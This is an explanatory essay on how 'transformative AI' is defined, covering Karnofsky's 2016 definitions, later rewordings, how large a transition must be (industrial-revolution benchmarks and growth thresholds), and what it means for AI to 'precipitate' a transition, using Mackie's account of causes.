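# Defining transformative AI by the transition it causes

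## What the definition says and where it came from

Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes the world about as much as farming or industrialisation did. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), defined the term in a May 2016 blog post, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Forecasters and AI policy researchers adopted it over the following years, and there are now several competing definitions that cover different systems. Karnofsky's term describes AI by its effect on the world, so whether a given system qualifies may depend on facts that have little to do with the system, such as what it costs to run or whether the law lets anyone use it. Most other names for advanced AI describe what a machine can do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), for instance, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual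 task a human can.

### Why a grant-maker wanted the term

Open Philanthropy ranked causes partly by importance, meaning how many people a problem affects and how deeply. In US policy, its staff had discussed changes worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Karnofsky thought some causes should be judged on a larger scale, by comparing the biggest thing that could happen in each with the most significant developments in history. He expected nothing in most causes to come close, but he considered AI an exception. He had in mind the agricultural (neolithic) and industrial revolutions, both of which he believed permanently changed the nature of civilisation. New technologies and ideas seem to have driven both revolutions, and people produced those by applying their intelligence, which is presumably why he thought a machine with some of the same intelligence might drive another. He also thought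 no one could dismiss a third such event as unprecedented, since two had happened in about 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300.

Karnofsky's definition sets aside consciousness and emotions because they do not bear on AI's impact on the world. It also does not require AI to be general or humanlike, so a system could count as transformative while lacking many abilities that people have. One of his examples was AI that speeds up science as a whole by reading the scientific literature, forming hypotheses and designing experiments. Another was AI that speeds up one very important field but is of limited use elsewhere. He also mentioned a leap in surveillance, if AI cut the labour needed to interpret large amounts of data, but said that whether this would count depended on how it played out.

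Karnofsky kept the term broad because systems with narrow but powerful abilities might bring different benefits and dangers from those of a superintelligence and still deserve a funder's attention. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years (by 2036) at 10% or more, and said an important reason was that many paths lead there, not all of which require copying most functions of the human brain. Some of that 10% therefore comes from the breadth of the definition and not from any belief about the pace of research. In a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, a group of AI researchers estimated when there would be a 10% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" (AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person). The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. Karnofsky had serious reservations about all such surveys because he suspected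 that people were answering off the cuff. But he thought high-level machine intelligence was mostly the more restrictive concept, so the survey's probabilities would, if anything, be too low for transformative AI.

In a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky named developments that could be very important without being transformative, such as widespread self-driving vehicles or automation with major economic effects. He also wrote that the idea of a globally catastrophic accident makes sense only for certain kinds of AI, and not for everything he would call transformative. The term describes the size of a system's effect, whether or not the system could cause such an accident.

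### Definition 1 and Definition 2

Karnofsky gave two definitions. Definition 1, which he called rough and conceptual, covers any AI that "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial ...". Because this leaves a lot to judgment, he added a more detailed Definition 2, under which AI counts as transformative if it fits at least one of three descriptions. These work quite differently, and are called here the scientist clause, the jobs clause and the technology clause.

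The scientist clause covers AI systems that can perform all the necessary functions of human scientists, with no human help, in developing another technology that "ultimately becomes widely credited with" being the most significant driver of a transition on the required scale. The first test is whether the systems have this ability, which a laboratory could in principle check by giving them the research and keeping people out of it. Karnofsky was explicit that they need only be able to work alone and could work with people in practice. He thought a mixed team of scientists and machines might well go faster, and stressed unaided research to distinguish such systems clearly from the AI of 2016. The second test is whether people widely come to believe that the resulting technology was the most significant driver of the transition.

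Suppose that AI systems become able to invent and perfect an extremely cheap source of energy without human help. When they first reach that ability, no one can tell whether they meet the scientist clause. That depends on whether anyone builds the power plants, whether cheap energy then remakes the economy, and whether people later credit the change to the energy source or to something else that happened in the same decades. Identical systems could therefore be classified differently depending on what happened after they were built.

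The jobs clause covers AI systems that can do the tasks that in 2016 made up the majority of full-time jobs worldwide, or more than half of total world wages, or both. The systems must do these tasks unaided and at a cost in the same range as employing people. A system could meet this description before it had displaced any workers or caused any transition. Karnofsky connected the clause to a transition only through two predictions. He predicted that such abilities would likely be enough for a major economic transformation, and that AI with such broad abilities would probably far surpass people in some areas and so also meet one of the other clauses.

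The jobs clause includes a cost condition, so the same software can fail while computing is expensive and pass a few years later with no change in what it can do. The thresholds for jobs and wages can also give different results because pay is unequal. The best-paid workers who together earn half of the world's wages are far fewer than half of all workers, so an AI that could do only well-paid office work might meet the wage threshold but not the jobs threshold. It would still satisfy the clause, because Karnofsky's wording joins the two thresholds with "and/or".

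By writing "currently (in 2016)", he fixed a baseline year. Without one, the set of jobs to be automated would keep changing. Once machines take over a task, few people hold jobs doing it, so the jobs left at any later date are largely the ones that machines cannot yet do as cheaply. A society could automate nearly all the work people did two generations earlier and still never automate 50% of the jobs that exist at the time. A fixed list of tasks avoids this problem, but it becomes less representative of the economy every year.

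The technology clause covers surveillance, autonomous weapons or any other "AI-centric technology" that becomes advanced enough to be the most significant driver of a transition on the required scale. Karnofsky distinguished this clause, in which AI is part of the technology that changes the world, from the scientist clause, in which AI does the research behind a technology that may contain no AI. The technology clause doesn't specify which tasks the AI must do or at what cost, and the AI need not work unaided. Although "sufficiently advanced to be" could be read as a remark about capability, the clause tests outcomes, because a surveillance system that no government ever switches on does not drive a transition, however advanced it is.

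Karnofsky wrote that "neither of the two definitions strictly implies the other". An AI that can do most of the jobs of 2016 at human cost would meet Definition 2 but not Definition 1 if every government banned it and life went on as before. Suppose instead that AI systems could have developed the decisive technology unaided, but human scientists developed it first. Read literally, the scientist clause is satisfied because the systems had the ability and the technology drove a transition, even though AI did not precipitate it. In the other direction, many modest AI systems might together bring the world economy into a new era by helping people without replacing them, with no single AI technology as the main driver. Definition 1 would then hold, but all three clauses of Definition 2 would fail. Only the technology clause seems to guarantee Definition 1, since whatever most drives a transition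 has presumably helped to precipitate it.

Karnofsky thought that anything that met Definition 2 would quite likely meet Definition 1. He also said he would use Definition 2 wherever the rest of his post, which argues for his 10% figure, needed more detail. Later writers mostly quote Definition 1. When Muehlhauser restated the organisation's position in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* (2019), he gave Definition 1 and the 10% figure without mentioning Definition 2. A reader could easily think that Karnofsky had estimated only the chance that a transition happens, when his estimate also covers the chance that AI becomes able to do certain work at a certain price.

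### Impact-based, capability-based and conditional definitions

The difference between the clauses reflects a broader difference between types of definition. An impact-based definition, such as Definition 1 or the technology clause, classifies an AI system by its effects on the world. A capability-based definition classifies it by the tasks it can perform, whether or not anyone uses it. AGI, high-level machine intelligence and superintelligence are defined this way. In a passage Karnofsky quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A conditional definition classifies a system by the effects it would have under stated conditions. For example, Ajeya Cotra's definition describes software that would speed up world economic growth tenfold if people used it everywhere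 it was profitable.

The wiki entry *Transformative AI* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, makes the usual distinction that AGI and superintelligence refer to capabilities, while transformative AI refers to effects on human well-being through the economy, state power, international security and so on. That is accurate for Definition 1. But the entry also reproduces Definition 2 in full, and the jobs clause in that definition refers only to capabilities and their cost.

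How much capability-based and impact-based definitions differ in practice depends on what one thinks could keep an ability from having its effects. Karnofsky expected that any superintelligence, AGI or high-level machine intelligence would meet at least the jobs clause. In a footnote on Open Philanthropy's original page for the post, he noted that such a system could miss Definition 2 if it cost too much to compete with human workers, but he considered this a fairly minor discrepancy because the cost of computing has generally fallen quickly. That is a fair answer for the jobs clause, since a few years of falling prices would close the gap. It does not help with the further step from the jobs clause to Definition 1, because an AGI that its owner keeps locked away fully meets the capability-based definition but not the impact-based one, however cheap computing becomes. Karnofsky hedged this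 step as well, with "likely (though not definitely)".

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, prefer "transformative AI" to capability terms such as "human-level AI" and AGI. They argue that those terms are poorly defined and do not necessarily point to what matters most for society, because AI could have very large effects well before it matched human cognition. However, Maas observes in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of terminology from the Institute for Law & AI, that people may only be able to judge whether a system was transformative in retrospect, once it has had time to spread through the economy. That makes a term based on impact awkward for a regulator, who would like to know before a system goes on sale whether a rule applies to it.

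Karnofsky moved towards capabilities when he returned to forecasting. *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021) described transformative AI as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future", then concentrated on PASTA, short for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. PASTA is any AI system, or collection of systems, that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. This is close to the scientist clause without its second half, since no technology has to change the world or be credited with doing so. Karnofsky partly wanted to shed what he called the unnecessary baggage of the AGI debate, because he thought something narrower would be enough. PASTA is still defined by what AI can do, and it is easier to put a date on an ability than on everything that has to follow from it.

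### How usage has spread

Maas collected 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI and sorted them into four groups, according to whether they focus on the form of the system, the path by which researchers might build it, its effects on society, or particular critical capabilities. Transformative AI is in the group on social effects and has six definitions. Only Karnofsky's, from 2016, mentions the agricultural or industrial revolution. Another, from the political scientist Michael Horowitz, covers AI that can go beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence. That definition describes a range of ability and includes no effect on society. The grouping is a little loose in this respect, since Maas also files under social effects the definition of AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Systems could meet that definition without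 any firm using them, so it is based on capability, although its subject is the economy.

The verbs in these definitions have also changed. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone compare four early wordings and find all of them somewhat ambiguous. Karnofsky defines transformative AI as AI that "precipitates" a transition. In 2018, Allan Dafoe described AI that *could* lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power. A year later, Baobao Zhang and Dafoe described AI whose long-term impacts *may* be as profound as those of the industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone emphasise "potential" in their own definition because, they argue, nobody can be certain in advance how a type of AI system will affect society. They define transformative AI as any AI technology with the potential for practically irreversible change that is broad enough to affect most important aspects of life. They use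 a stronger term, "radically transformative AI", for change on the scale that Karnofsky meant.

The words "could" and "potential" turn an impact-based definition into something like a conditional one, but without stating the conditions. Many technologies could change society irreversibly under some circumstances, and unless the definition specifies which circumstances count, people who agree on the wording can still disagree about nearly every case.

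Other restatements have changed the content while keeping Karnofsky's name or his benchmarks. In economics, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *ETAI White Paper* (2024) attributes to him a definition that also requires the transition to take place "over a much shorter time period" than the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Neither of his 2016 definitions contains that condition, although he remarked in passing that AI might transform the economy quickly. *Transformative AI and Scenario Planning for AI X-risk*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay that builds on Maas's review, keeps the two revolutions only as loose benchmarks and defines transformative AI by "significant, irreversible changes broad enough to impact all of society". Electricity would meet that definition but probably not Karnofsky's.

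### A schema for comparing definitions

All these wordings fit one form. A system is transformative if it stands in causal relation R to a transition of size S, under conditions C, by time T. A transition here is a lasting, society-wide change in how people live, produce or hold power. R may be as loose as "contributes to" or as strict as "is the main driver of". C is whatever the definition stipulates about the rest of the world, such as wide deployment or a certain price. If C is empty, the test is what actually happens. T covers both the date by which the transition must have happened and the speed at which it happens, which writers often confuse.

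| Wording | R: causal relation | S: size of transition | C: conditions | T: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition 1 | precipitates | agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger | none stated | none stated |
| Definition 2, scientist clause | could do all the research behind the technology that people credit as main driver | same | the AI can do the research unaided | "ultimately" |
| Definition 2, jobs clause | none | none | cost close to that of human workers | no deadline; tasks and wages of 2016 |
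| Definition 2, technology clause | is the most significant driver of | same as Definition 1 | none stated | none stated |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone | has the potential to lead to | practically irreversible change in most important aspects of life | none stated | none stated |
| Stanford Digital Economy Lab | precipitates | same as Definition 1 | none stated | much faster than the earlier revolutions |

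The jobs clause fits the form badly because it has nothing under R or S. It counts as a definition of *transformative* AI only with the added premise that AI of that kind would cause a transition. Anyone who doubts that premise, perhaps because they expect laws or slow-moving firms to prevent one, has no reason to accept the clause as a test.

Forecasters can also fill in an empty cell however they like. Two people with the same beliefs about AI research can give very different probabilities for "transformative AI by 2036" if one takes T to be the year in which world output has visibly changed and the other accepts, as Muehlhauser does in a footnote, effects that are more or less "locked in" by then. Definition 1 does fill in S, but in Muehlhauser's experience most people who come across the definition still take it to mean something much smaller than Open Philanthropy intended, partly because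 they have heard so much talk of a "4th industrial revolution".

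## How large the transition has to be

Transformative AI, as Muehlhauser uses the term, would change the world much more than electricity did. In a note for Open Philanthropy, he responded to readers who pictured a "4th industrial revolution" by plotting six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. All six stay nearly flat for thousands of years, then rise sharply soon after 1800. The changes that followed the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and the two world wars look small by comparison. So do those of the second and third industrial revolutions (roughly, electricity and computers), which a fourth would presumably resemble.

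### Six measures of the industrial revolution

The data come from *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, a long study that Muehlhauser finished as a personal project. He listed the aspects of well-being that seemed most basic to him and looked for a measure of each with estimates going back to about 1000 BCE. For physical health, he used life expectancy at birth. The world average probably stayed between 25 and 30 years for most of history, and by 2000 it was about 36 years above its pre-industrial peak. For economic well-being, he used GDP per person and the share of people in extreme poverty. Nearly everyone lived in extreme poverty until the nineteenth century. The economist Brad DeLong estimated that world GDP per person stayed between about $90 and $200 (in 1990 prices) from ancient times to 1800, then reached $6,539 in 2000.

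The other measures concern people's power to live as they want. Muehlhauser took two of them, energy capture and war-making capacity, from the historian Ian Morris. Energy capture is the food, fuel and raw materials each person uses in a day. Muehlhauser used war-making capacity, an odd measure of well-being, as a proxy for technology in general. His reasons were that a society able to fly bombs round the world in hours can move passengers and goods as quickly, and that historians have unusually good records of wars. His sixth measure is the share of people living in a democracy, which was under 1% in 1800.

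The agreement among the six curves is weaker evidence of one enormous change than it looks, because some of it comes from the choice of data. Morris's figures cover only the leading regions of East and West. The democracy ratings begin in 1800, so Muehlhauser entered zero for every earlier year. He found no usable long-run figures for happiness, social life or slavery, though he considers slavery a better guide to political freedom than democracy. In a companion post, *Three wild speculations*, he guesses that slavery might not have tracked the other curves until about 1900, and he is unsure whether happiness improved as dramatically as the rest. He sums up recorded history as "Everything was awful for a very long time, and then the industrial revolution happened." The jump in the curves does survive on a logarithmic scale, which matters because steady growth can look like a sudden bend on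 an ordinary axis.

Curing every cancer would fall far short of this benchmark. Muehlhauser estimates that it would add 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States and less elsewhere, under a tenth of the gain since 1800.

Muehlhauser dates the industrial revolution to about 1760–1830 but counts gains up to 2000, and most of the gain in income came late. DeLong estimates that GDP per person was only $300 in 1850 and $679 in 1900. Counting only up to 1850 would give a rise of about half, compared with the more than thirtyfold rise Muehlhauser finds. The gains he counts therefore include those from electricity, antibiotics and the computer. For convenience, he assumes that the industrial revolution caused all the later gains, and he admits that this is quite plausibly wrong.

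### Three levels of transformation

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also treat the industrial revolution as the start of growth that has sustained itself ever since. They think people talk past each other because "transformative" covers changes of very different sizes. They compare four earlier definitions, and even the two that name a historical event, Karnofsky's and Zhang and Dafoe's, do not explain what would make a change comparable to it.

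Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue that all transformative changes are practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo them. Getting rid of electricity now would disrupt healthcare and trade so badly that a great many people would die. Nuclear weapons changed war permanently because states know how to build and use them. Transformative changes differ in breadth (how many areas of life they reach) and extremity (how much they change those areas). Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone combine these into three levels.

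| Level | Change that the AI has the potential to cause | Historical comparison | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | practically irreversible, mainly in one domain such as war or education | nuclear weapons | wide use of AI surveillance or drone swarms |
| Transformative | practically irreversible, and broad enough to affect most important aspects of life | electricity, the internal combustion engine | automated decision-making, or machines that people operate by talking to them |
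| Radically transformative | the same, and extreme enough to change measures of human progress radically or to reverse trends that seemed irreversible | the agricultural and industrial revolutions | systems that can together do most economically relevant tasks |

General-purpose technologies belong at the middle level. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone adopt a definition in which such a technology starts with much room for improvement and becomes widely used, with many applications and many spillover effects on other activities. Its main sign is a rise in productivity across the economy. They cannot name a single technology that reached the top level by itself. Scholars disagree about how much the steam engine, the obvious candidate, contributed, and both revolutions seem to have come from clusters of technologies interacting with other changes in society. They suggest that AI might be an exception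 because it is a method that produces many technologies.

The scheme uses the plain term "transformative AI" for changes on the scale of electricity, which is close to the reading Muehlhauser was trying to correct. The literature now uses the term for at least two sizes of transformation, though *Transformative AI and Scenario Planning for AI X-risk* calls it well defined there. The paper describes transformative AI as a "revolutionary" general-purpose technology, but "general-purpose technology" fits the smaller size better.

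The levels are hard to apply in some cases. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use the QWERTY keyboard as a mild example of lock-in, since typists have kept to a poor layout for well over a century. Read literally, the lowest level might include the keyboard, because it requires a lasting change in one domain but not a large one. The levels also assume that breadth and extremity rise together, an assumption the two researchers say they made for pragmatic reasons. But an AI weapon that gave one state permanent military dominance would be extreme and, at first, narrow. And "radical changes to the metrics used to measure human progress" could mean either that incomes and lifespans rise sharply or that people start measuring progress differently. The comparison with the industrial revolution suggests the first meaning, but CFG's *Beyond the AI Hype*, a think-tank report for European policymakers,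 adopts the second in its phrase "redefining metrics of human progress".

### Growth of 20 to 30% a year

Forecasters need a threshold they can quantify. Ajeya Cotra, who built a forecasting model at Open Philanthropy, explained hers to Filan (2021) in the interview *Forecasting Transformative AI*. She took an impact like that of the industrial revolution to mean a tenfold speedup, with the world economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, gives Cotra's threshold as about 20–30% annual growth in gross world product (GWP).

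An economy that grows by a fraction *g* each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. The historical rates below come from an *Economist* feature quoted in Outside the Beltway's *A Bullish View of AI That's Not So Bullish*.

| Growth per year | Period or threshold | Years to double | Output after ten years, if it starts at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | average before 1700 | about 690 | 1.01 |
| 0.5% | 1700–1820 | 139 | 1.05 |
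| 1.9% | end of the nineteenth century | 37 | 1.21 |
| 2.8% | twentieth-century average | 25 | 1.32 |
| 20% | lower end of the threshold | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| 30% | upper end of the threshold | 2.6 | 13.8 |

"Ten times faster" is approximate. Ten times the twentieth-century average growth rate of 2.8% is 28%, but because of compounding, cutting the doubling time from 25 years to 2.5 takes annual growth of about 32%. The lower end, 20%, is only about seven times the average. These differences hardly matter for forecasting, though they might matter for settling a bet.

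The factor of ten comes from history. In the data Davidson uses, GWP growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so another step of the same size would take it to 30%. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu likewise says that the industrial revolution raised growth perhaps tenfold or slightly more. The pattern has only two steps, and estimates of output in 5000 BCE are bound to be rough, but it does tie the threshold to the events in Karnofsky's definition.

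An economy can also grow very fast while recovering from a collapse. To avoid counting mere recovery, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) requires annual GWP to exceed 130% of its highest level in any previous year. If a war cut world output by 40% and output then grew by 50% in a year, it would still be 10% below its old peak, so the year would not count.

Few economists expect growth anywhere near 20% a year. In a survey that Davidson cites, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in GDP per person would average less than 5% a year to 2100, though he notes that the survey did not prompt them to think about advanced AI. *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* (Harford, 2025) reports more recent forecasts, which differ widely. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth over the next few years. ARK Invest, an investment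 manager, considers growth of 7% a year plausible, and the research group Epoch AI has suggested that growth could exceed 20% once certain preconditions hold.

ARK's figure of 7% growth is two and a half times the twentieth-century average but falls well short of Cotra's test. Yet an economy growing at that rate for 80 years would end more than 200 times as large as it began. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets a lower threshold, which ARK's figure might meet. It uses a definition based on total factor productivity, the part of output that extra labour and capital do not account for. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the definition requires this productivity to grow at three to five times its historical average rate or more. If that average were 1% a year, productivity growth of 3 to 5% would be enough.

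### Whether the computer age already qualifies

The philosopher Magnus Vinding applied the comparison with the industrial revolution to the recent past. He pointed out that the world economy grew almost threefold between 1760 and 1840, and about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020, a period of the same length. If the earlier period sets the standard, the computer age seems to have met it already, and one could argue that existing software has precipitated such a transition (leaving aside how much of the growth software caused).

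Vinding is clearly right about total growth, although the thirtyfold figure is probably too high. At *The Economist*'s twentieth-century average of 2.8% a year, output would grow about ninefold in 80 years. That average includes the First World War and the Depression, so the true figure may well be between ninefold and thirtyfold. But the same source gives growth of only 0.5% a year for 1700–1820, which would lower the total for the earlier period too. Output grew more in the computer age on either set of numbers.

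The computer age also had a higher growth rate than the industrial revolution. Over 80 years, threefold growth is about 1.4% a year and thirtyfold growth is about 4.3%. Vinding adds that output more than tripled between 1940 and 1965 alone, so it grew by a larger factor in those 25 years than in the 80 years of the industrial revolution. Although the computer age multiplied output by ten times as much as the industrial revolution did, its growth rate was only about three times as high, well short of a tenfold increase.

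The conclusion changes if one looks for a break with the earlier trend. On *The Economist*'s figures, output grew by 0.1% a year for the 17 centuries before 1700. Annual growth then rose to 0.5% by 1820, 1.9% by the end of the nineteenth century and 2.8% in the twentieth. Nothing similar happened after 1940. According to Davidson, GDP per person in the United States, which economists usually take to represent the technological frontier, has grown at about 2% a year since 1870, and recent data suggest a slowdown if anything. Extrapolating the earlier trend would have missed the industrial revolution but roughly predicted growth in the computer age.

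Muehlhauser evidently means the break, since he talks about bends in curves, and that is also the best reading of Karnofsky's definition. Total growth is a poor test because steady growth eventually passes it. At 2.8% a year, output rises thirtyfold in 123 years without any acceleration. But a break takes time to show. By 1820, near the end of the usual dates for the industrial revolution, the growth rate had risen only fivefold, so the revolution would still have failed the tenfold rule.

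Vinding concluded that the definition is too vague for anyone to forecast the year transformative AI will arrive. Karnofsky agreed that he could not simply hand the definition to professional forecasters, but said he had seen no better way of pointing at what he meant.

### Changes in welfare and power

Vinding also objected that AI could bring about a completely different future without much change in growth. A government might use AI surveillance to make its rule permanent while the economy grows at 2% a year. Dafoe's "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" would cover that case, but the growth threshold would not.

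Karnofsky's use of the agricultural revolution as a benchmark is another reason to look beyond wealth. Farming took people from small bands of hunter-gatherers to large settled societies. But on his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky guesses that quality of life fell noticeably as farming spread, and that more people came to live under hierarchy and even slavery. The growth it brought took thousands of years to become visible. If the agricultural revolution belongs in the definition, it is mainly because it changed how people lived and who had power over them.

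Even during the industrial revolution, rising material living standards did not necessarily bring better health or working hours, according to an LSE economic history post (2022) on England's early industrial phase. *The Pursuit of Well-Being* argues more generally against relying on material wealth alone, and recommends also measuring lifespan, mental capabilities, security and people's part in their own government.

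AI could widen the gap between output and living standards. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a review of economic models, finds that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth and lower labour's share of income. Both changes would break patterns that have long held in rich economies. Wages could rise or fall. If output grew tenfold while labour's share dropped from 60% to 5%, workers' total earnings would fall by a sixth. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors define transformative AI by productivity alone, and treat income distribution, decision-making power and human well-being as questions for research.

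CFG chose Dafoe's wording for its own report because it found the alternatives unclear and wanted something broad. But the wording doesn't specify how large a "radical" change must be, and its "or" means that a change in power alone is enough. During the 80 years Vinding calls the computer age, one superpower collapsed and another rose. Many people would call that a radical change in power, yet it hardly shows on Muehlhauser's chart. Among economic criteria, CFG lists a looser threshold that Microsoft has used, $100 billion in profit, which is less than a thousandth of annual world output.

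One way to give "radical" a scale is to ask how large a catastrophe would reverse the gains in Muehlhauser's curves, since he applies "transformative" to ruin as well as progress. Returning people to pre-industrial lifespans, incomes and freedoms would be as large a change as the industrial revolution, and no catastrophe in recorded history has done that. By his estimates, the Black Death killed about 9.7% of the world's population, and the First World War and the 1918 flu together killed about 4.1%, yet neither changed the long-run course of the curves. He multiplied the second figure by roughly four and guessed, "somewhat arbitrarily", that he would start to worry seriously about a transformative effect if a disaster killed 15% of the world's people within three decades, or about 1.1 billion people when he wrote.

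However, a death toll is a poor measure of power. Muehlhauser thought global authoritarian rule could bend the curves far enough without killing a billion people. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone allow for this at their top level, which includes reversing trends that people had thought irreversible. If AI helped return the share of people living in democracies to its 1800 level, and kept it there, that would qualify regardless of what happened to GWP.

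## What it means for AI to precipitate a transition

A large enough transition might happen while people are using advanced AI without AI contributing much to it. Definition 1 therefore requires the AI to precipitate the transition, but Karnofsky did not say how much the AI must contribute. In ordinary English, to precipitate something is to bring it on suddenly or early. Historians often write that the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand precipitated the First World War, but few mean that it mattered more than the alliances and armies that made a general war possible.

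### Four causal relations

Karnofsky used several causal expressions in 2016, apparently without meaning to distinguish them. He wrote that AI could "precipitate" a transition, that new technologies largely drove the earlier revolutions, and that AI able to do most jobs would likely be "sufficient for a major economic transformation". Two clauses of Definition 2 refer to the "most significant driver". These expressions could describe at least four different causal relations.

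AI would be a necessary condition if the transition could not have happened without it. Necessity alone is too weak a test of whether AI precipitated the transition, because a modern economy also needs roads and people who can read, and nobody would say that roads precipitated the transition. The test can also be too strict. AI could precipitate a transition without being strictly necessary for it, if biotechnology would have brought about the same transition had AI failed.

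AI would be a sufficient condition if its existence guaranteed the transition. Probably no technology guarantees a transition, since a war or a shortage of electricity could always prevent one.

AI would be a trigger if it set off a change for which everything else was ready, as a match does in a room full of gas. This sense is closest to the ordinary meaning of "precipitates", and it allows the trigger to be small compared with what it sets off. AI would be the largest cause if it contributed more than any other factor. Establishing that requires measuring each factor's contribution, which is difficult.

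### A short circuit and a fire

Most things that people call causes are neither necessary nor sufficient. *Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) gives an account of such causes that fits AI fairly well. In its main example, experts conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. The short circuit was not necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It was not sufficient either, because the house would not have burned without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right place. The experts mean that the short circuit, the flammable material and the lack of a sprinkler were together enough to start the fire, and that the other conditions would not have been enough without the short circuit. Mackie called a cause of this kind an *inus* condition, which stands for an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

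He also put this as a formula. Let P be the result, A the supposed cause, X the other conditions that A needs, and Y all the other combinations that would produce P. Then P happens if and only if

(A and X) or Y.

Someone who says that A caused P is usually claiming that the formula holds, that A and X were both present, and that Y was absent. For AI, P might be a rise in world growth to 30% a year. X might include cheap energy, enough computer chips and laws that let firms use the technology. Y would cover ways of reaching the same growth without AI. Mackie pointed out that people can have good reason to make such a claim without being able to list everything in X and Y. They could therefore know that AI had caused a transition long before they understood what else the transition had required.

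The flammable material is an inus condition too, so the formula does not explain why the experts name the short circuit. Mackie explained this by saying that people look for causes against a background, which he called the causal field. Suppose a man who was exposed to radiation develops skin cancer. The radiation may be the cause if we ask why he has cancer now and did not have it before, but not if we ask why he has it when other men with the same exposure do not, because then it is part of the background they share. Mackie thought the choice to treat a feature as background or as a possible cause was generally arbitrary.

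The same choice of comparison arises with AI. Suppose growth takes off in the 2040s. Compared with the 2030s, the difference will be AI if AI was the last condition to arrive, or cheap energy if capable AI had already existed for a decade without enough power. Compared with a country that had the same AI systems but no takeoff, the difference will be something else, perhaps to do with law. A definition can avoid much of this ambiguity by fixing the comparison, for instance with the same world at the same date but without AI of that kind, so that it no longer matters which condition arrived last.

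That comparison has its own difficulty, since something else might have produced the same outcome. In an example Mackie discusses, Smith and Jones commit a crime, but if they had not, the head of their criminal organisation would have sent others to commit it. Mackie still counts Smith and Jones as the cause. By the same reasoning, if one company's AI sets off a transition, it is still the cause even if a rival's system would have done the same six months later.

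Mackie was less sure about cases in which two sufficient causes operate together. In one example, lightning strikes a barn full of straw just as a tramp throws a burning cigarette into it, and either would have started the fire. He thought people would hesitate to call either one the cause, and that they were free to adopt a rule for such cases. The same problem could arise if five companies released equally capable AI systems in the same month, because the transition might still happen if any one of them were removed. It seems best to apply "precipitates" to AI of a certain kind taken together. Otherwise, we might have to say that no AI system caused the transition, even though AI plainly did.

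### Whether software has already qualified

Vinding used recent economic growth to show that "precipitates" rules out little. He argued that the world economy could not have grown as much as it did between 1940 and 2020 without software, which was a major component of that growth but only one factor among several. If being a necessary component is enough to precipitate a transition, and if the growth was large enough to count as one, existing software is already transformative.

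His example is weaker for the early part of the period, because few firms owned a computer before 1965. Software could have been necessary for only some of the later growth. But the general point holds, and he expected future growth to have a mixture of causes too.

Vinding also described a harder case, in which growth rises tenfold while software's share of the economy stays roughly constant. The software would be critical to the faster growth but no more prominent than before, and he thought it unclear whether it would qualify, even under Definition 2. A constant share does not seem a good reason to exclude it. Electricity accounts for a small share of spending in a rich country, but most of the economy would stop without it. Whether the software qualifies should depend on how fast the economy would have grown without the improvement in software, which can't be inferred from software's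 share of spending.

Karnofsky's phrase "most significant driver" deals with the example of post-war growth, because software would have to outweigh schooling, trade, oil and every other cause, and Vinding himself describes it as one factor among several. But Definition 1 lacks the phrase. The phrase is also less demanding than it sounds, since the largest of ten causes might account for only 12% of a transition.

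The other phrase, "widely credited", appears only in the scientist clause, where it applies to the technology that AI systems could develop and not to the AI. It replaces the question of what caused a transition with the question of what people think caused it, which is easier to investigate, for example by surveying historians or reading textbooks. But the definition leaves open whether most people have to agree or only those who have studied the matter, and a popular belief about the cause could be wrong.

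### Two factors that need each other

Contributions to a transition can be hard to rank. Suppose, for example, that world growth is 3% a year and rises to 30% only if both advanced AI and very cheap energy are available.

| Advanced AI | Very cheap energy | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 3% |
| yes | no | 3% |
| no | yes | 3% |
| yes | yes | 30% |

A natural measure of a factor's contribution is how much growth would fall without it. This matches an idea from Mackie's later book. *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe* summarises the idea as saying that, in the circumstances, the effect would not have happened without the cause. Removing either AI or cheap energy drops growth from 30% to 3%, so each gets credit for 27 percentage points. The credits add up to 54 points, although growth rose by only 27.

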